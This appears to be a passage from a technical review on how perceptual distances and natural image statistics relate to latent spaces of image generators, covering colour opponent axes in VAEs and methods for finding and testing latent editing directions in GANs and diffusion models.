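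| Quantity | Low and medium bit rates | High bit rates |
|---|---|---|
| Error in rebuilding the point | −0.68 to −0.40 | −0.18 at 4.67 bits |
| Sensitivity of the distance between rebuilt points | 0.49 at 2.03 bits | 0.31 at 4.67 bits |
| Sensitivity of the distance between codes | Positive | Up to 0.90 |

The first two relations weaken at high rates, because an autoencoder with plenty of bits can also reconstruct rare points accurately. The distance between codes, the measure that concerns latent space, tracks the density best.

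The test on real images used TID2013, a collection of 3,000 distorted pictures that people had rated against 25 originals. Distances between the codes of pretrained image compressors correlated with the ratings at up to 0.77, compared with 0.63 for SSIM, a widely used hand-designed measure. Compressors trained only to reduce pixel error did about as well as those trained with MS-SSIM, except at low bit rates. So a latent space can acquire distances that resemble human ratings without any human judgments in its training. The networks' architecture may contribute to this resemblance, along with the training data. They use divisive normalisation, in which the activity of other units scales down each unit's response, and neuroscientists use the same operation to model visual neurons.

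### Counting the statistics twice

If perceptual distances already contain image statistics, using such a distance as a training loss counts those statistics twice. Training averages the loss over a dataset, so common images have more influence than rare ones. A perceptual distance also penalises a given pixel error more heavily near common images. If one sort of image is eight times as common as another, a pixel loss gives it eight times the total weight, while a perceptual loss with γ = 1/3 gives it sixteen times the weight.

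As expected, Hepburn and colleagues found that image compressors trained with MS-SSIM rather than pixel error performed better on low-contrast images, which are more probable, and worse on images far from the centre of the distribution. They then trained autoencoders only on random noise and tested them on real photographs using PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels. The autoencoder trained with a pixel loss scored 13.2, the one trained with MS-SSIM scored 18.9 and the one trained with NLPD scored 21.2. The 8-decibel gap between the lowest and highest scores corresponds to roughly a sixfold difference in squared error, which the pixel loss is designed to minimise.

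A loss can thus bring natural image statistics into a network trained without natural images. In latent diffusion, the autoencoder's training penalises errors in perceptual features, so regularities in its latent space may come from the training photographs, the loss or both. Changing only the photographs would not remove the loss's contribution.

### A distance computed from denoising

The density of an image is a single number, so it cannot explain why a change in one direction is easier to see than an equally large change in another. Human thresholds depend on direction, and differ, for example, between shifts in hue and shifts in saturation. *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data* (Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues, 2025) derives a distance that accounts for direction, the Information-Estimation Metric (IEM). It relies on the score, the gradient of the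 log-probability of a noisy image. The score points towards the pixel changes that would raise the probability fastest, and diffusion models learn it through denoising.

To compare images x₁ and x₂, one multiplies both by a signal strength γ (unrelated to the exponent above) and adds the same random noise w, with variance γ, to each. The next step is to compute the score at both noisy images, subtract one from the other, and average the squared length of the difference over many draws of noise. Summing the averages over all signal strengths up to a cut-off Γ gives the squared distance:

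IEM² = ∫₀^Γ E‖score(γx₁ + w) − score(γx₂ + w)‖² dγ

When γ is small, the noise hides everything but coarse structure. As γ grows, finer differences begin to count.

For normally distributed data, the integral has an exact solution. Take one axis on which the data have variance λ, and two points a distance Δ apart. The noisy values have variance γ²λ + γ, and the score of a normal distribution is minus the distance from the mean divided by the variance. The noise and the mean cancel in the subtraction, leaving a difference of size γΔ/(γ²λ + γ) = Δ/(1 + γλ). With no cut-off,

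IEM² = ∫₀^∞ Δ²/(1 + γλ)² dγ = Δ²/λ

The IEM is therefore Δ/√λ, the displacement measured in standard deviations. A displacement of 2 counts as 2/10 = 0.2 on an axis with variance 100, but as 2 on an axis with variance 1. With several axes, the squares add up to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Changes that are unusual for the data count for more, which fits the intuition that people notice a slightly crooked eye more readily than a slightly darker photograph.

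The cut-off Γ determines how much weight the distance gives to directions in which the data hardly vary. With a finite Γ, the integral becomes Δ²Γ/(1 + Γλ). At Γ = 1/4, the two displacements count as 0.20 and 0.89, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to about 4.6.

For other distributions, sensitivity depends on how sharply the log-probability curves around an image, so the simple relation between density and sensitivity can fail. In a normal distribution, density falls away from the centre, yet the IEM is equally sensitive everywhere. In a distribution with two separate peaks, it is most sensitive in the improbable gap between them. If the peaks were two categories of image, people should be best at noticing small changes near the boundary. Ohayon and colleagues did not test this prediction.

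An informative IEM is compatible with the 2023 study, in which Hepburn and colleagues found that the gradient of log-probability carried little information about sensitivity. They tested the gradient's size at an image and its component along the distortion, whereas the IEM uses the change in the gradient from one image to another, at many noise levels. In the normal example, sensitivity stays constant even though the gradient is zero at the mean and grows with distance from it.

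### How well it predicts human judgments

Ohayon and colleagues trained a denoiser on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without using its labels. With Γ = 1/4, the resulting IEM predicted human ratings on TID2013 and two similar datasets about as well as the leading distances trained on human judgments. It did poorly on a dataset of textures, where people are expected to judge two different patches of the same brick wall as more alike than a patch and its blurred copy. A variant that gives more weight to differences in log-probability, with Γ increased to a million, beat every competitor on textures except one designed for textures, but did poorly on the ordinary photographs.

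One version did well on both, but it used human judgments to learn how to weight the log-probability differences. No principle yet exists for choosing the weighting or the cut-off. The statistics of photographs therefore provide a family of distances, and choosing the one that suits a given dataset reintroduces some human judgment.

Optimising an image to minimise a distance can reveal flaws that correlations on fixed datasets miss. In another test, Ohayon and colleagues started from a very noisy copy of a photograph and adjusted it to minimise each distance to the original, while keeping the total pixel error constant. Minimising the IEM gave clean images with the original's overall structure, but minimising the other distances left visible artefacts. The comparison slightly favours the IEM because it had a special optimisation schedule, although the other distances also reached low values.

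The denoising process can also supply a distance. Lew, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FoMo*, mixed a photograph with noise and let FLUX, a text-to-image diffusion model, denoise the result. Light noise gives a near copy with altered details, while heavy noise preserves only the broad layout. The amount of noise serves as the distance between the two images. People compared two such pairs, made from different photographs, and chose the pair whose images looked more alike. They chose the pair made with less noise in 90.2% of 5,713 responses.

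Much of that agreement is unsurprising, because more noise destroys more of the original. Agreement rose from 64.3% when the noise levels were at most ten steps apart, out of the model's 50, to 99.8% when they were more than 40 steps apart. The results of training on these labels are more informative. Lew and colleagues used them to fit a distance to features from a pretrained vision network. Its correlation with human ratings on PIPAL, a demanding benchmark, was 0.733, compared with 0.622 for the best of four human-labelled training sets. Part of the gain came from a better training objective, but the largest set of human ratings they tried reached only 0.625 with the same objective. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, since training on 10,000 generated pairs gave 0.741. The variety of images might explain it, because the human-rated set contained distortions of only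 81 photographs.

Natural image statistics offer a simple explanation for the match. Fine detail carries little energy, so noise hides it first and denoising restores it last. People also judge images as similar when they share a layout but differ in detail. However, FLUX was trained on captioned images, so this experiment does not rule out a contribution from human descriptions.

### How learned distances work

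Most studies of latent spaces measure image change with a learned distance, usually LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. LPIPS passes two images through a vision network and records the responses at several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of responses to length one, subtracts one image's list from the other's and multiplies each entry by a weight. It then squares the results, averages them over positions and adds up the layers:

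d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers of the average of ‖w ⊙ (y − y₀)‖²

Here y and y₀ are the scaled responses, w holds the weights and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments. In most of them, a person chose which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. Training adjusts the weights so that the distances predict these choices. In the usual version, the network itself stays fixed, so with a network called VGG, training adjusts only 1,472 weights.

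Calibration makes only a modest difference. Averaged over six test sets, uncalibrated networks trained to classify photographs agreed with people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance. The ceiling is 73.9%, because people disagree with one another. The networks therefore closed roughly a third to a half of the gap between pixel distance and the ceiling without learning from any similarity judgments. On the outputs of real image-processing software, calibration added at most 1.5 percentage points.

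Networks trained without class labels matched human judgments about as well as the classifiers did. One of them came from BiGAN, a GAN that also learns to convert images into codes. Networks with random weights barely improved on simple formulas, so most of the agreement comes from training on images rather than from network design alone.

LPIPS also covers only part of perception. Zhang and colleagues used patches of 64 × 64 pixels to focus on low-level similarity. Whole images can be alike in one respect and different in another, so *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collects separate judgments for aspects such as lighting, pose and background. No single distance can match all of these judgments, so a latent space that fits LPIPS well may still arrange poses or categories very differently from the way people do.

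### The circularity problem

When a latent metric H based on LPIPS matches human similarity ratings, the match is a test of LPIPS on the images the generator can make. We learn very little from it about how the latent space is arranged, because H adapts to any arrangement. In the earlier two-number example, a step of 0.1 in the first number moved the image by a distance of 1. If a second generator stretches that number tenfold, the same two images are 1 apart in its code, but the first entry of H drops from 100 to 1, so the measured distance is still 1. Rotating or twisting the latent space also leaves the measured distance unchanged, as long as the path follows the same sequence of images.

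A test of the latent space must measure something that depends on the codes, such as whether equal steps in the code look equally large. LPIPS can replace human observers in this test, but if the generator's training loss used LPIPS or similar network features, as is common in image synthesis, training has already favored codes that suit that distance. Even without such a loss, the generator and the LPIPS network may have learned from similar photographs and be insensitive to the same image differences. An IEM does not need calibration to human judgments, but it may also have learned from photographs similar to the generator's.

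Direct human judgments, like those Wang and Ponce collected, avoid this circularity. Where collecting them is too expensive, a researcher can repeat the measurement with distances built in different ways and run it on an untrained generator as a control. Agreement among several learned distances offers only modest reassurance. For example, Lew and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 between their noise levels and four distances, but all four distances were fitted partly to human judgments.

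### What could cause the agreement

Several causes would produce the same correlations. Human vision may have adapted to the statistics of images, which is the efficient coding hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perceptual similarity follows from any representation that predicts important structure in the world, which would make physical scenes the common source of image statistics and perceptual similarity. Masking could also explain part of the relation between density and sensitivity.

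Quirks of a single dataset are the least likely explanation for why these distances agree with human judgments. Distances trained on one set of photographs predict people's ratings of others, and some distances need no training set. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023) compute one by solving a least-squares problem for the images being compared. Because such a distance uses no training set, dataset quirks cannot explain any agreement with human judgments.

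Image statistics and physical scenes are much harder to separate, because ordinary photographs reflect both. One could train one denoiser on photographs with an altered balance of coarse and fine detail, and another on rendered scenes with normal detail but impossible lighting. If image statistics explain the agreement, training on the altered photographs should reduce the IEM's match with human ratings more than training on the impossible lighting does. None of these studies made that comparison. Even a clear result would only identify which statistics are enough to predict human discrimination. To show that those statistics shaped human vision, researchers would have to change what observers see over a long period and find that their discrimination thresholds change accordingly.

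## Colour in the autoencoders of image generators

Researchers have measured the structure of colour in human vision, in photographs and in the autoencoders of several image generators, so colour is a good case for comparing the two explanations. The autoencoders order colours along roughly the same axes as human vision. But the colours in photographs also vary along roughly those axes, so the match alone does not show which explanation is right.

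### Opponent colour

The human eye has three kinds of cone cell, most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths (L, M and S). Cells further along the visual pathway respond to sums and differences of the cone signals. The sum of L and M gives a light–dark axis, the difference between them gives a roughly red–green axis, and the difference between S and the other two gives a roughly blue–yellow axis. Vision scientists call this opponent colour because light from one end of a colour axis excites a cell and light from the other end inhibits it.

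The colour names are approximate. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, note that colour-opponent cells in macaques follow the cone differences, which do not line up with the red, green, blue and yellow that people see as unmixed. A model's colour axes could therefore match early vision without matching how colours appear to people, or the reverse.

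The axes of early vision are also an efficient way to encode natural scenes. L and M cones respond to overlapping ranges of light, so their signals usually rise and fall together. Suppose each signal has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. Then

variance of (L + M)/√2 = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9

variance of (L − M)/√2 = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, and the sum carries 95% of the variance. Buchsbaum and Gottschalk (1983) and Ruderman and colleagues (1998) applied this kind of decorrelation to all three cone types. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the result that decorrelating cone responses to natural scenes gives one light–dark axis and two opponent colour axes, which closely match those of early human vision.

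### Maps made with flat colours

A latent diffusion model's autoencoder turns an image into a grid with several numbers at each position. The first number at every position makes up channel 1, the second makes up channel 2, and so on. Stable Diffusion's VAE has four channels. In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) encoded 300 images, each a single flat colour, and averaged each channel over the grid, which left four numbers per colour. They then applied PCA.

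| Component | Share of variance | What changes along it | Main channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6% | Dark to light | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 31.7% | Green to magenta | 3, then 4 |
| 3 | 13.5% | Blue to orange | 4, then 3 |
| 4 | 0.2% | Nothing visible | 1 and 2 |

In the plane of the second and third components, the hues formed a ring in their usual order.

Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, did the same with 400 flat colours in the VAE of FLUX.1, a newer generator with 16 channels. Three components accounted for 100% of the variance. The colours filled a double cone with black and white at its tips. The angle around the black–white axis gave the hue, and the distance from the axis gave the saturation. The VAEs of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image had a similar arrangement. Pach and colleagues could read the eventual colours from the latents partway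 through generation, without running the decoder, and recoloured chosen objects by moving the latents within the double cone.

Much of this geometry would appear with almost any encoder. The red, green and blue pixel values fully specify a flat colour, so flat colours can vary in only three independent ways. More informatively, FLUX's encoder barely bends this three-dimensional set, since a strongly curved set would spread over more than three components. But a nearly linear encoder keeps the hue ring automatically. The six pure hues are corners of the cube of possible RGB values, and they form a regular hexagon when viewed along the cube's diagonal from black to white. A linear encoder can stretch or slant the hexagon, but it preserves the order of the hues.

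The ranking of the components also comes partly from the RGB values themselves. For colours spread evenly over hue, saturation and brightness, PCA on the raw RGB values already puts light–dark first, with about 73% of the variance, and gives the other two components about 14% each. In Stable Diffusion, however, the green–magenta axis has more than twice the variance of the blue–orange axis, and this difference does not appear in the raw values. Arias and colleagues suggest that the axes correspond to peaks in the hue distribution of LAION-2B, the collection of images used to train Stable Diffusion, but they do not test this statistically.

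The classic hue cancellation experiment on people has a similar weakness. An observer adds red, green, blue or yellow light to a coloured light until the mixture looks neutral, and the amounts needed at each wavelength trace out opponent curves. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*, simulated this with a network whose output equals its input. It produced human-like curves whether the input was in RGB, cone signals or opponent signals. Other choices of added light gave less human-like curves, so the resemblance came largely from the lights used in the test. Studies of latent colour also need to check whether their results depend on the choice of test stimuli.

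### Maps made with photographs

Santamaria and colleagues used photographs instead of flat colours to study the VAEs of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and FLUX.2, which have between 4 and 32 channels. They encoded a photograph, added a constant δ to one channel at every grid position, and decoded the result. Small values of δ changed the colours but not the content. Changing a single channel usually produced a mixture of colour changes, and several channels could shift an image towards the same colour, so the opponent axes are combinations of channels.

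They also looked for the image patterns to which each encoder responds most strongly. For this they encoded a million patches of 16 × 16 pixels and fitted a matrix M that predicts the codes from the pixels:

Z ≈ MX

Each column of X holds the pixels of one patch, and the same column of Z holds its code. Singular value decomposition splits M into image patterns, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the encoder responds to it. An encoder that preserved all patterns equally would have equal singular values, and no colours would stand out. In all five VAEs, the most colourful of the leading patterns lay along two opponent directions. This result is better evidence than the flat-colour maps, because the RGB format alone does not produce it.

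The matrix describes some of these encoders only roughly. Santamaria and colleagues passed codes from the linear encoder to the real decoder and measured how much of the VAE's normal output this recovered. For the small patches, it recovered about two thirds in the FLUX models, 23% in SDXL and nothing in Stable Diffusion 3. For images of 64 × 64 pixels, it recovered between 58% and 74% in all five models. Similar opponent directions appeared in these larger images, so the finding probably does not depend on the poor fits.

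Finally, Santamaria and colleagues used the axes to build a tool for producing exact colours. On one set of colour codes, it raised FLUX's accuracy to 81%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method, although the earlier method did better on a second set. These results confirm that the axes control colour, but they are not separate evidence that the axes are opponent, because the team found them by measuring colour changes in CIELAB, a standard colour space whose own axes are already light–dark, green–red and blue–yellow.

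### Colour and shape share channels

If colour were encoded separately from shape, the colour channels would carry no information about shape. Arias and colleagues tested this with 80 grey images of simple patterns. They kept one channel at a time, set the others to zero and measured how much structural similarity to the original remained. Channel 1, which mostly carries brightness, retained 72% of the similarity achieved with all four channels. Channel 4, the main blue–orange channel, retained 56%, although the images contained no colour. Channel 3, the main green–magenta channel, retained almost none.

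The mixing also shows up when the shifts get large. As Santamaria and colleagues increased δ, the colour difference rose steadily, while the structure of the image stayed nearly intact at first and then deteriorated, with visible damage to edges and textures. A straight step towards stronger blue in these latent spaces eventually damages the image of a chair, even though people can easily imagine the same chair in a much stronger blue.

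### Do the axes come from perceptual losses?

These VAEs are usually trained with a perceptual loss, LPIPS, as the measure of reconstruction error, so the opponent axes could have come from that loss. However, older methods found such axes without one. In work from 2000 cited by Santamaria and colleagues, Hoyer and Hyvärinen applied independent component analysis, a purely statistical method, to patches of colour photographs and obtained separate light–dark and opponent colour features.

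Santamaria and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder from scratch on small photographs. In both the VAE and the plain autoencoder, which has no noise in its codes, models with only three channels encoded brightness in one channel and the opponent axes in the other two. The diagonal posterior explains this for the VAE, but the plain autoencoder's result is more puzzling because its objective favours no particular rotation of the channels. Santamaria and colleagues do not report the reconstruction loss for these models, so it is unclear whether a perceptual loss is necessary.

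Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, offer part of an answer. They analysed linear networks that learn to reproduce images by reducing squared pixel error. Such a network learns each principal component of the images separately. In a one-layer network that starts near zero, the strength with which the output reproduces a component grows as

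σ(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here t is training time, and λ is larger for components along which the images vary more. If λ is 10 for light–dark and 1 for a colour axis, then at t = 0.3 the network reproduces light–dark at 95% strength and the colour axis at 26%. Stopping training at any finite time leaves the network more sensitive to the directions in which photographs vary most, with no human judgments involved. But the theory describes the network's mapping from input to output, which would stay the same if the channels in between were rotated. It therefore explains why some colour directions are stronger than others, but not why a single channel should line up with one of them.

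### Thresholds, similarity and categories

Having the right axes is a modest achievement compared with matching other measurements of human vision, such as detection thresholds. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) compared 50 vision networks with these thresholds. The colours that people cannot distinguish from a given colour form an ellipse around it. For each of 18 reference colours, they sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 outside, then selected the 250 whose codes were closest to the reference code. The score is the number of colours that were both selected and inside the ellipse, divided by the number that were either. The best network scored about 0.22, and the VAE of Stable Diffusion 3 did poorly.

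These scores are hard to interpret. Choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would put about 125 inside the ellipse, for a score of about 0.33 (125/375). Even the best network scored below this chance level, which suggests that the scores were not calculated as described. The maps of similar colours are more informative. In many networks, the regions stretched in partly the same direction as the human ellipses but differed in size and boundaries. The regions for Stable Diffusion's VAE were fragmented.

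Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025), as described by Ehab and colleagues, compared 16 networks with human similarity judgments of 93 colours. Only CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, reproduced the human arrangement of the colours in detail. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) reports that a simple algorithm based on wavelets, which break an image into patterns of different sizes, predicted human colour judgments significantly better than leading image classifiers did.

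How closely a network's colour categories match people's depends strongly on the task it was trained for. In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) tested whether networks sort standard colour samples into the same eight categories as people, such as red, brown and purple. A baseline that assigned each sample to the nearest typical colour in RGB gave 68% agreement. Object recognition networks reached 76%, and CLIP's image network reached 89%. Among 24 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, agreement ranged from 16% to 82%. Networks trained for semantic tasks such as recognising objects did well, while those trained for autoencoding and denoising did worse than the RGB baseline.

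Because the images were identical, their statistics cannot explain that range, so the training task must matter as well. Reconstruction, the main task of a generator's autoencoder, was one of the tasks that did not produce human-like categories. Akbarinia did not test the VAEs of image generators, but this result makes it unlikely that their hue rings are divided where people divide them.

### Changing the colours of the training images

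Human early vision encodes colour along nearly the same axes as a decorrelated code for photographs, so an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs would show these axes even if its training included nothing about human vision. Separating perception from natural image statistics requires training on photographs whose colour correlations differ from those of the natural world, so that the decorrelated axes change but the human axes don't.

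Benjamin and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of an image classifier responds to a small change in hue. Sensitivity followed how common each hue was in the training photographs, and its peaks roughly matched those of human sensitivity. When they trained the same kind of network on photographs with every hue shifted by 90 degrees, the peaks shifted accordingly. This is good evidence that, in classifiers, the match with human sensitivity depends on the colours in the training set.

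Harris and colleagues got a more mixed result from the same shift. In their ordinary classifiers, most colour-sensitive units preferred green or magenta, opposite corners of the RGB cube. After the shift, the most common preferences moved to the RGB corners nearest the expected hues, and only a smaller group of units, tuned to orange-red, moved by exactly 90 degrees. When they shuffled the red, green and blue channels at random, most opponent units disappeared. So whether opponent units develop depends on the training images, and the RGB format influences which colours they prefer. The green–magenta axis in Stable Diffusion may therefore be partly a product of the RGB format.

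No one appears to have run the test on an image generator's autoencoder. A 90-degree shift would be a poor choice there, because it would roughly swap two perpendicular colour axes and leave the same pair in place. A 45-degree shift would avoid this. Training one set of autoencoders with a pixel loss and another with LPIPS would also show how much the perceptual loss contributes, since the network inside LPIPS would still have learned from photographs with normal colours.

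| Main source of the colour axes | After the shift, with a pixel loss | After the shift, with LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | Axes turn by 45 degrees | Axes turn by 45 degrees |
| Perceptual loss | No consistent opponent axes | Axes stay in place |
| RGB format | Axes stay in place | Axes stay in place |

Inverting the green values of every training photograph would test the light–dark axis, which a hue shift does not. Green would then fall wherever red and blue rise, so the images would vary most from green to magenta instead of from dark to light. Edges and shapes would survive, and viewers would still see light and dark. An autoencoder that reflects the statistics of its training images should make green–magenta its strongest axis.

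## Directions tested by moving latent codes

The colour studies mostly encoded chosen images and measured the codes. Researchers can also do the reverse, changing a code and looking at the image the generator produces from it. This shows directly how moving in a given direction changes the image, but each method for choosing directions has its own assumptions about what to look for.

### Directions fitted to labels

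The age direction in StyleGAN2 came from a regression on photographs of known age. InterFaceGAN, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a classifier instead. They generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN, a forerunner of StyleGAN, and a separate network scored each face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear support vector machine on 70% of the codes. This classifier finds a flat boundary in latent space with one group on each side. The direction n is the vector of length one perpendicular to the boundary, and the edit is

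z_edit = z + αn

The product nᵀz is the code's signed distance from the boundary, and the edit raises it by α. The boundaries classified 95.6% to 100% of the remaining extreme faces correctly. On the other 480,000 faces, many of them ambiguous, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Small edits changed the attribute and kept the person recognisable, but at distances beyond about 5 the person no longer looked the same. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far from a boundary, so such edits move the code outside the region the generator was trained on.

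A successful edit proves that the generator can vary an attribute along a straight path through its codes, but not that the model represents the attribute as a separate unit. If one vector makes a face older and another makes it smile, a weighted sum of the two should do both, and a classifier trained on the label "old and slightly smiling" would find that sum just as easily. The choice of labels determines which direction in a continuum of usable ones the classifier finds. Shen and colleagues also marked 4,000 generated faces as flawed and fitted a boundary in the same way. Moving codes along the resulting "quality" direction repaired some of the flaws, although this kind of quality is a property of the generator's output, not of faces.

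An edit along a latent direction is also weak evidence that the direction matches a unit of human perception. Stronger evidence would have to show that people respond differently to that direction than to neighbouring ones, for example by noticing smaller steps along it.

A failed edit is also weak evidence, because the method may have missed a usable direction. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) distinguishes the images a model can produce from those its users can steer it towards, and reports a user study in which text-to-image models were consistently hard to steer.

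### Directions found without labels

GANSpace, which Härkönen and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds directions with principal component analysis. It samples many codes zᵢ, records the activity yᵢ that each produces in an early layer of the generator, and computes the principal components of that activity. With the leading components as the columns of V and the average activity μ, each image has the coordinates xᵢ = Vᵀ(yᵢ − μ). A linear regression then finds the matrix U that best recovers the codes from these coordinates by minimising

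Σ ‖U xᵢ − zᵢ‖²

Each column of U is a latent direction for one component. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* that the components with the most variance need not produce the changes people notice most.

Another way to choose directions is to use the eigenvectors of the latent metric H. If Hv = λv, a short step of length ε along v moves the image by a distance of about ε√λ, so the image changes most along the eigenvector with the largest λ. Wang and Ponce found that in BigGAN, moving along the leading eigenvectors changed an animal's head direction, size and closeness, while moving along those with smaller λ changed the background and shading.

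Since H depends on the code, an eigenvector found at one code might not have the same effect at another. Wang and Ponce measured how strongly the eigenvectors from one code changed the image at a second code, and correlated these strengths with the second code's eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was 0.93 in BigGAN. In the two versions of StyleGAN, it was 0.87 to 0.89 in W and 0.64 to 0.73 in Z, which is consistent with W being less bent than Z.

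Wang and Ponce show that the principal components of a layer's activity, which GANSpace uses, roughly correspond to the leading eigenvectors of H. GANSpace and the eigenvector method are therefore not independent, and if both find head pose, that is only slightly stronger evidence than if one did. Wang and Ponce's H also relies on LPIPS, so it has the circularity of learned distances.

The eigenvectors of H are always perpendicular, but the directions that correspond to attributes may not be. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (Schön, Selvan and Petersen, 2022) used a method by Voynov and Babenko that can drop this restriction. The method learns a set of directions together with a second network, which takes the images from before and after a step and predicts the step's direction and size. This favours directions whose effects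 are easy to tell apart. Schön and colleagues applied the method to a GAN and a VAE trained on 246,016 slices from chest CT scans. Both models had directions for width, height, size, rotation, vertical position, thickness, breast size and the slice's position along the body. Forcing the directions to be perpendicular made them more entangled.

Few people have looked at many cross-sections of chests, so these directions are more likely to come from anatomy and scanning practice than from human vision. The names are less certain than the directions, because a researcher with no medical training chose them, and a radiologist might have recognised other changes.

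### Editing the bottleneck of a diffusion model

Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2021, and diffusion models have since largely replaced the GANs they were designed for. Because a diffusion model builds an image over many steps, an edit has to specify both where and when to intervene. Kwon and colleagues add a vector Δh to the activity h of the bottleneck. At step t the network predicts the noise ε in the current image xₜ, and the next image has two parts:

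xₜ₋₁ = √āₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − āₜ) · ε) / √āₜ

Dₜ = √(1 − āₜ₋₁) · ε

Pₜ is the current estimate of the clean image, and Dₜ adds back the noise required for the next step. The number āₜ rises from near 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. Kwon and colleagues use the edited activity only in Pₜ, because editing both terms would produce changes that nearly cancel. Suppose the edit changes the predicted noise by Δε, with āₜ = 0.50 and āₜ₋₁ = 0.52. In the next image, the Pₜ term then changes by −0.72Δε and the Dₜ term would change by +0.69Δε if it were edited too. Editing both would leave a change of only −0.03Δε, about 4% of the effect of editing Pₜ alone.

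Treating the two parts separately mainly amplifies the edit. Haas and colleagues got very similar pictures by editing both parts with a larger vector, which avoids running the network twice at every step. According to *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), which builds on the method, the method applies the edit only in the early steps, runs the middle steps normally, and adds fresh noise in the last steps.

Kwon and colleagues report that the same shift Δh has a similar effect on different images, and that the effect grows linearly with the size of the shift. They tested models of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and portraits. But they found their directions with CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, so human descriptions determined which directions they looked for.

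Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, searched without captions or labels. They computed the latent metric JᵀJ for the noisy image x, with bottleneck activity in place of image features. Its leading eigenvectors v are the directions of greatest change. Park and colleagues then edited the noisy image once, at a single step:

x_edit = x + γ[ε(x + v) − ε(x)]

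Here γ sets the strength of the edit. Using the difference between two noise predictions gave cleaner pictures than adding v directly. Edits at the very start of generation changed coarse attributes such as age or species, while edits with 60% of the steps remaining changed details such as nose colour or facial expression.

These directions were much less universal than those in GANs. A direction found for one image worked on others at the start of generation but not when 60% of the steps remained. The directions also stayed more alike from step to step in a model trained on aligned celebrity faces than in one trained on ImageNet. Some of the order in face generators may therefore arise because their training sets are narrow. In Stable Diffusion, the directions also depended on the prompt. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions made the picture more like a lion.

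Researchers still use both bottleneck codes and noise codes. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that the bottleneck codes of different artists' work form separate clusters at every noise level tested. Because artists also differ in their subjects, the clusters may not represent style alone. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) extends the latent metric to noise codes, which, unlike GAN codes, are not low-dimensional.

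### Sliders for current generators

FLUX and many other recent generators are transformers without the narrow middle layer that Kwon and colleagues edited. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, therefore changed the network's weights. For a prompt such as "picture of a monster", they generated about 5,000 images, converted them into CLIP embeddings and computed the principal components vᵢ. For each component they trained a slider, which is a small adjustment to the cross-attention layers. Instead of using a layer's weights W₀, the model uses W₀ + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few numbers to learn. Training minimises

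Σ (1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ))

where Δφᵢ is the change in the image's CLIP embedding when slider i is on. The loss is lowest when each slider moves images along its own component. Most of the experiments used a fast version of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, but the method also worked on FLUX.

A slider's target is a direction in CLIP, so the slider is not a direction in the generator's latent space. The generator produces the images, but CLIP determines which differences among them count as large. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's biases carry over to the sliders. When they replaced CLIP with DINOv2, a vision network trained without captions, the sliders gave similar overall diversity, though each encoder did better on some prompts. The variety therefore probably doesn't depend on captions, but the two encoders may divide it along different axes.

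The evidence from people is also indirect. Participants judged grids of slider images more diverse than ordinary outputs of the same model in 72.4% of comparisons, and more useful in 66.0%. But a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named the sliders, and the participants did not judge whether the names fitted.

The amount of variation differed between prompts. The 50th component for "person" varied about as much as the 20th for "waterfalls". Gandikota and colleagues link this to how often each subject appears in the training data, although people may also vary more than waterfalls in ways that CLIP detects.

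### How people name directions

Schwettmann and colleagues asked people to describe directions in their own words. They used a BigGAN trained on photographs of places and generated four kinds of scene: cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets). Random directions tend to change many things at once, so they searched for directions d of length one that changed the activity of a chosen layer as little as possible:

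minimise ‖G_ℓ(z + d) − G_ℓ(z)‖²

Here G_ℓ is the part of the generator up to layer ℓ. The study used 64 codes with 20 directions each, applied every direction in all four kinds of scene, and collected 5,120 descriptions. These contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once.

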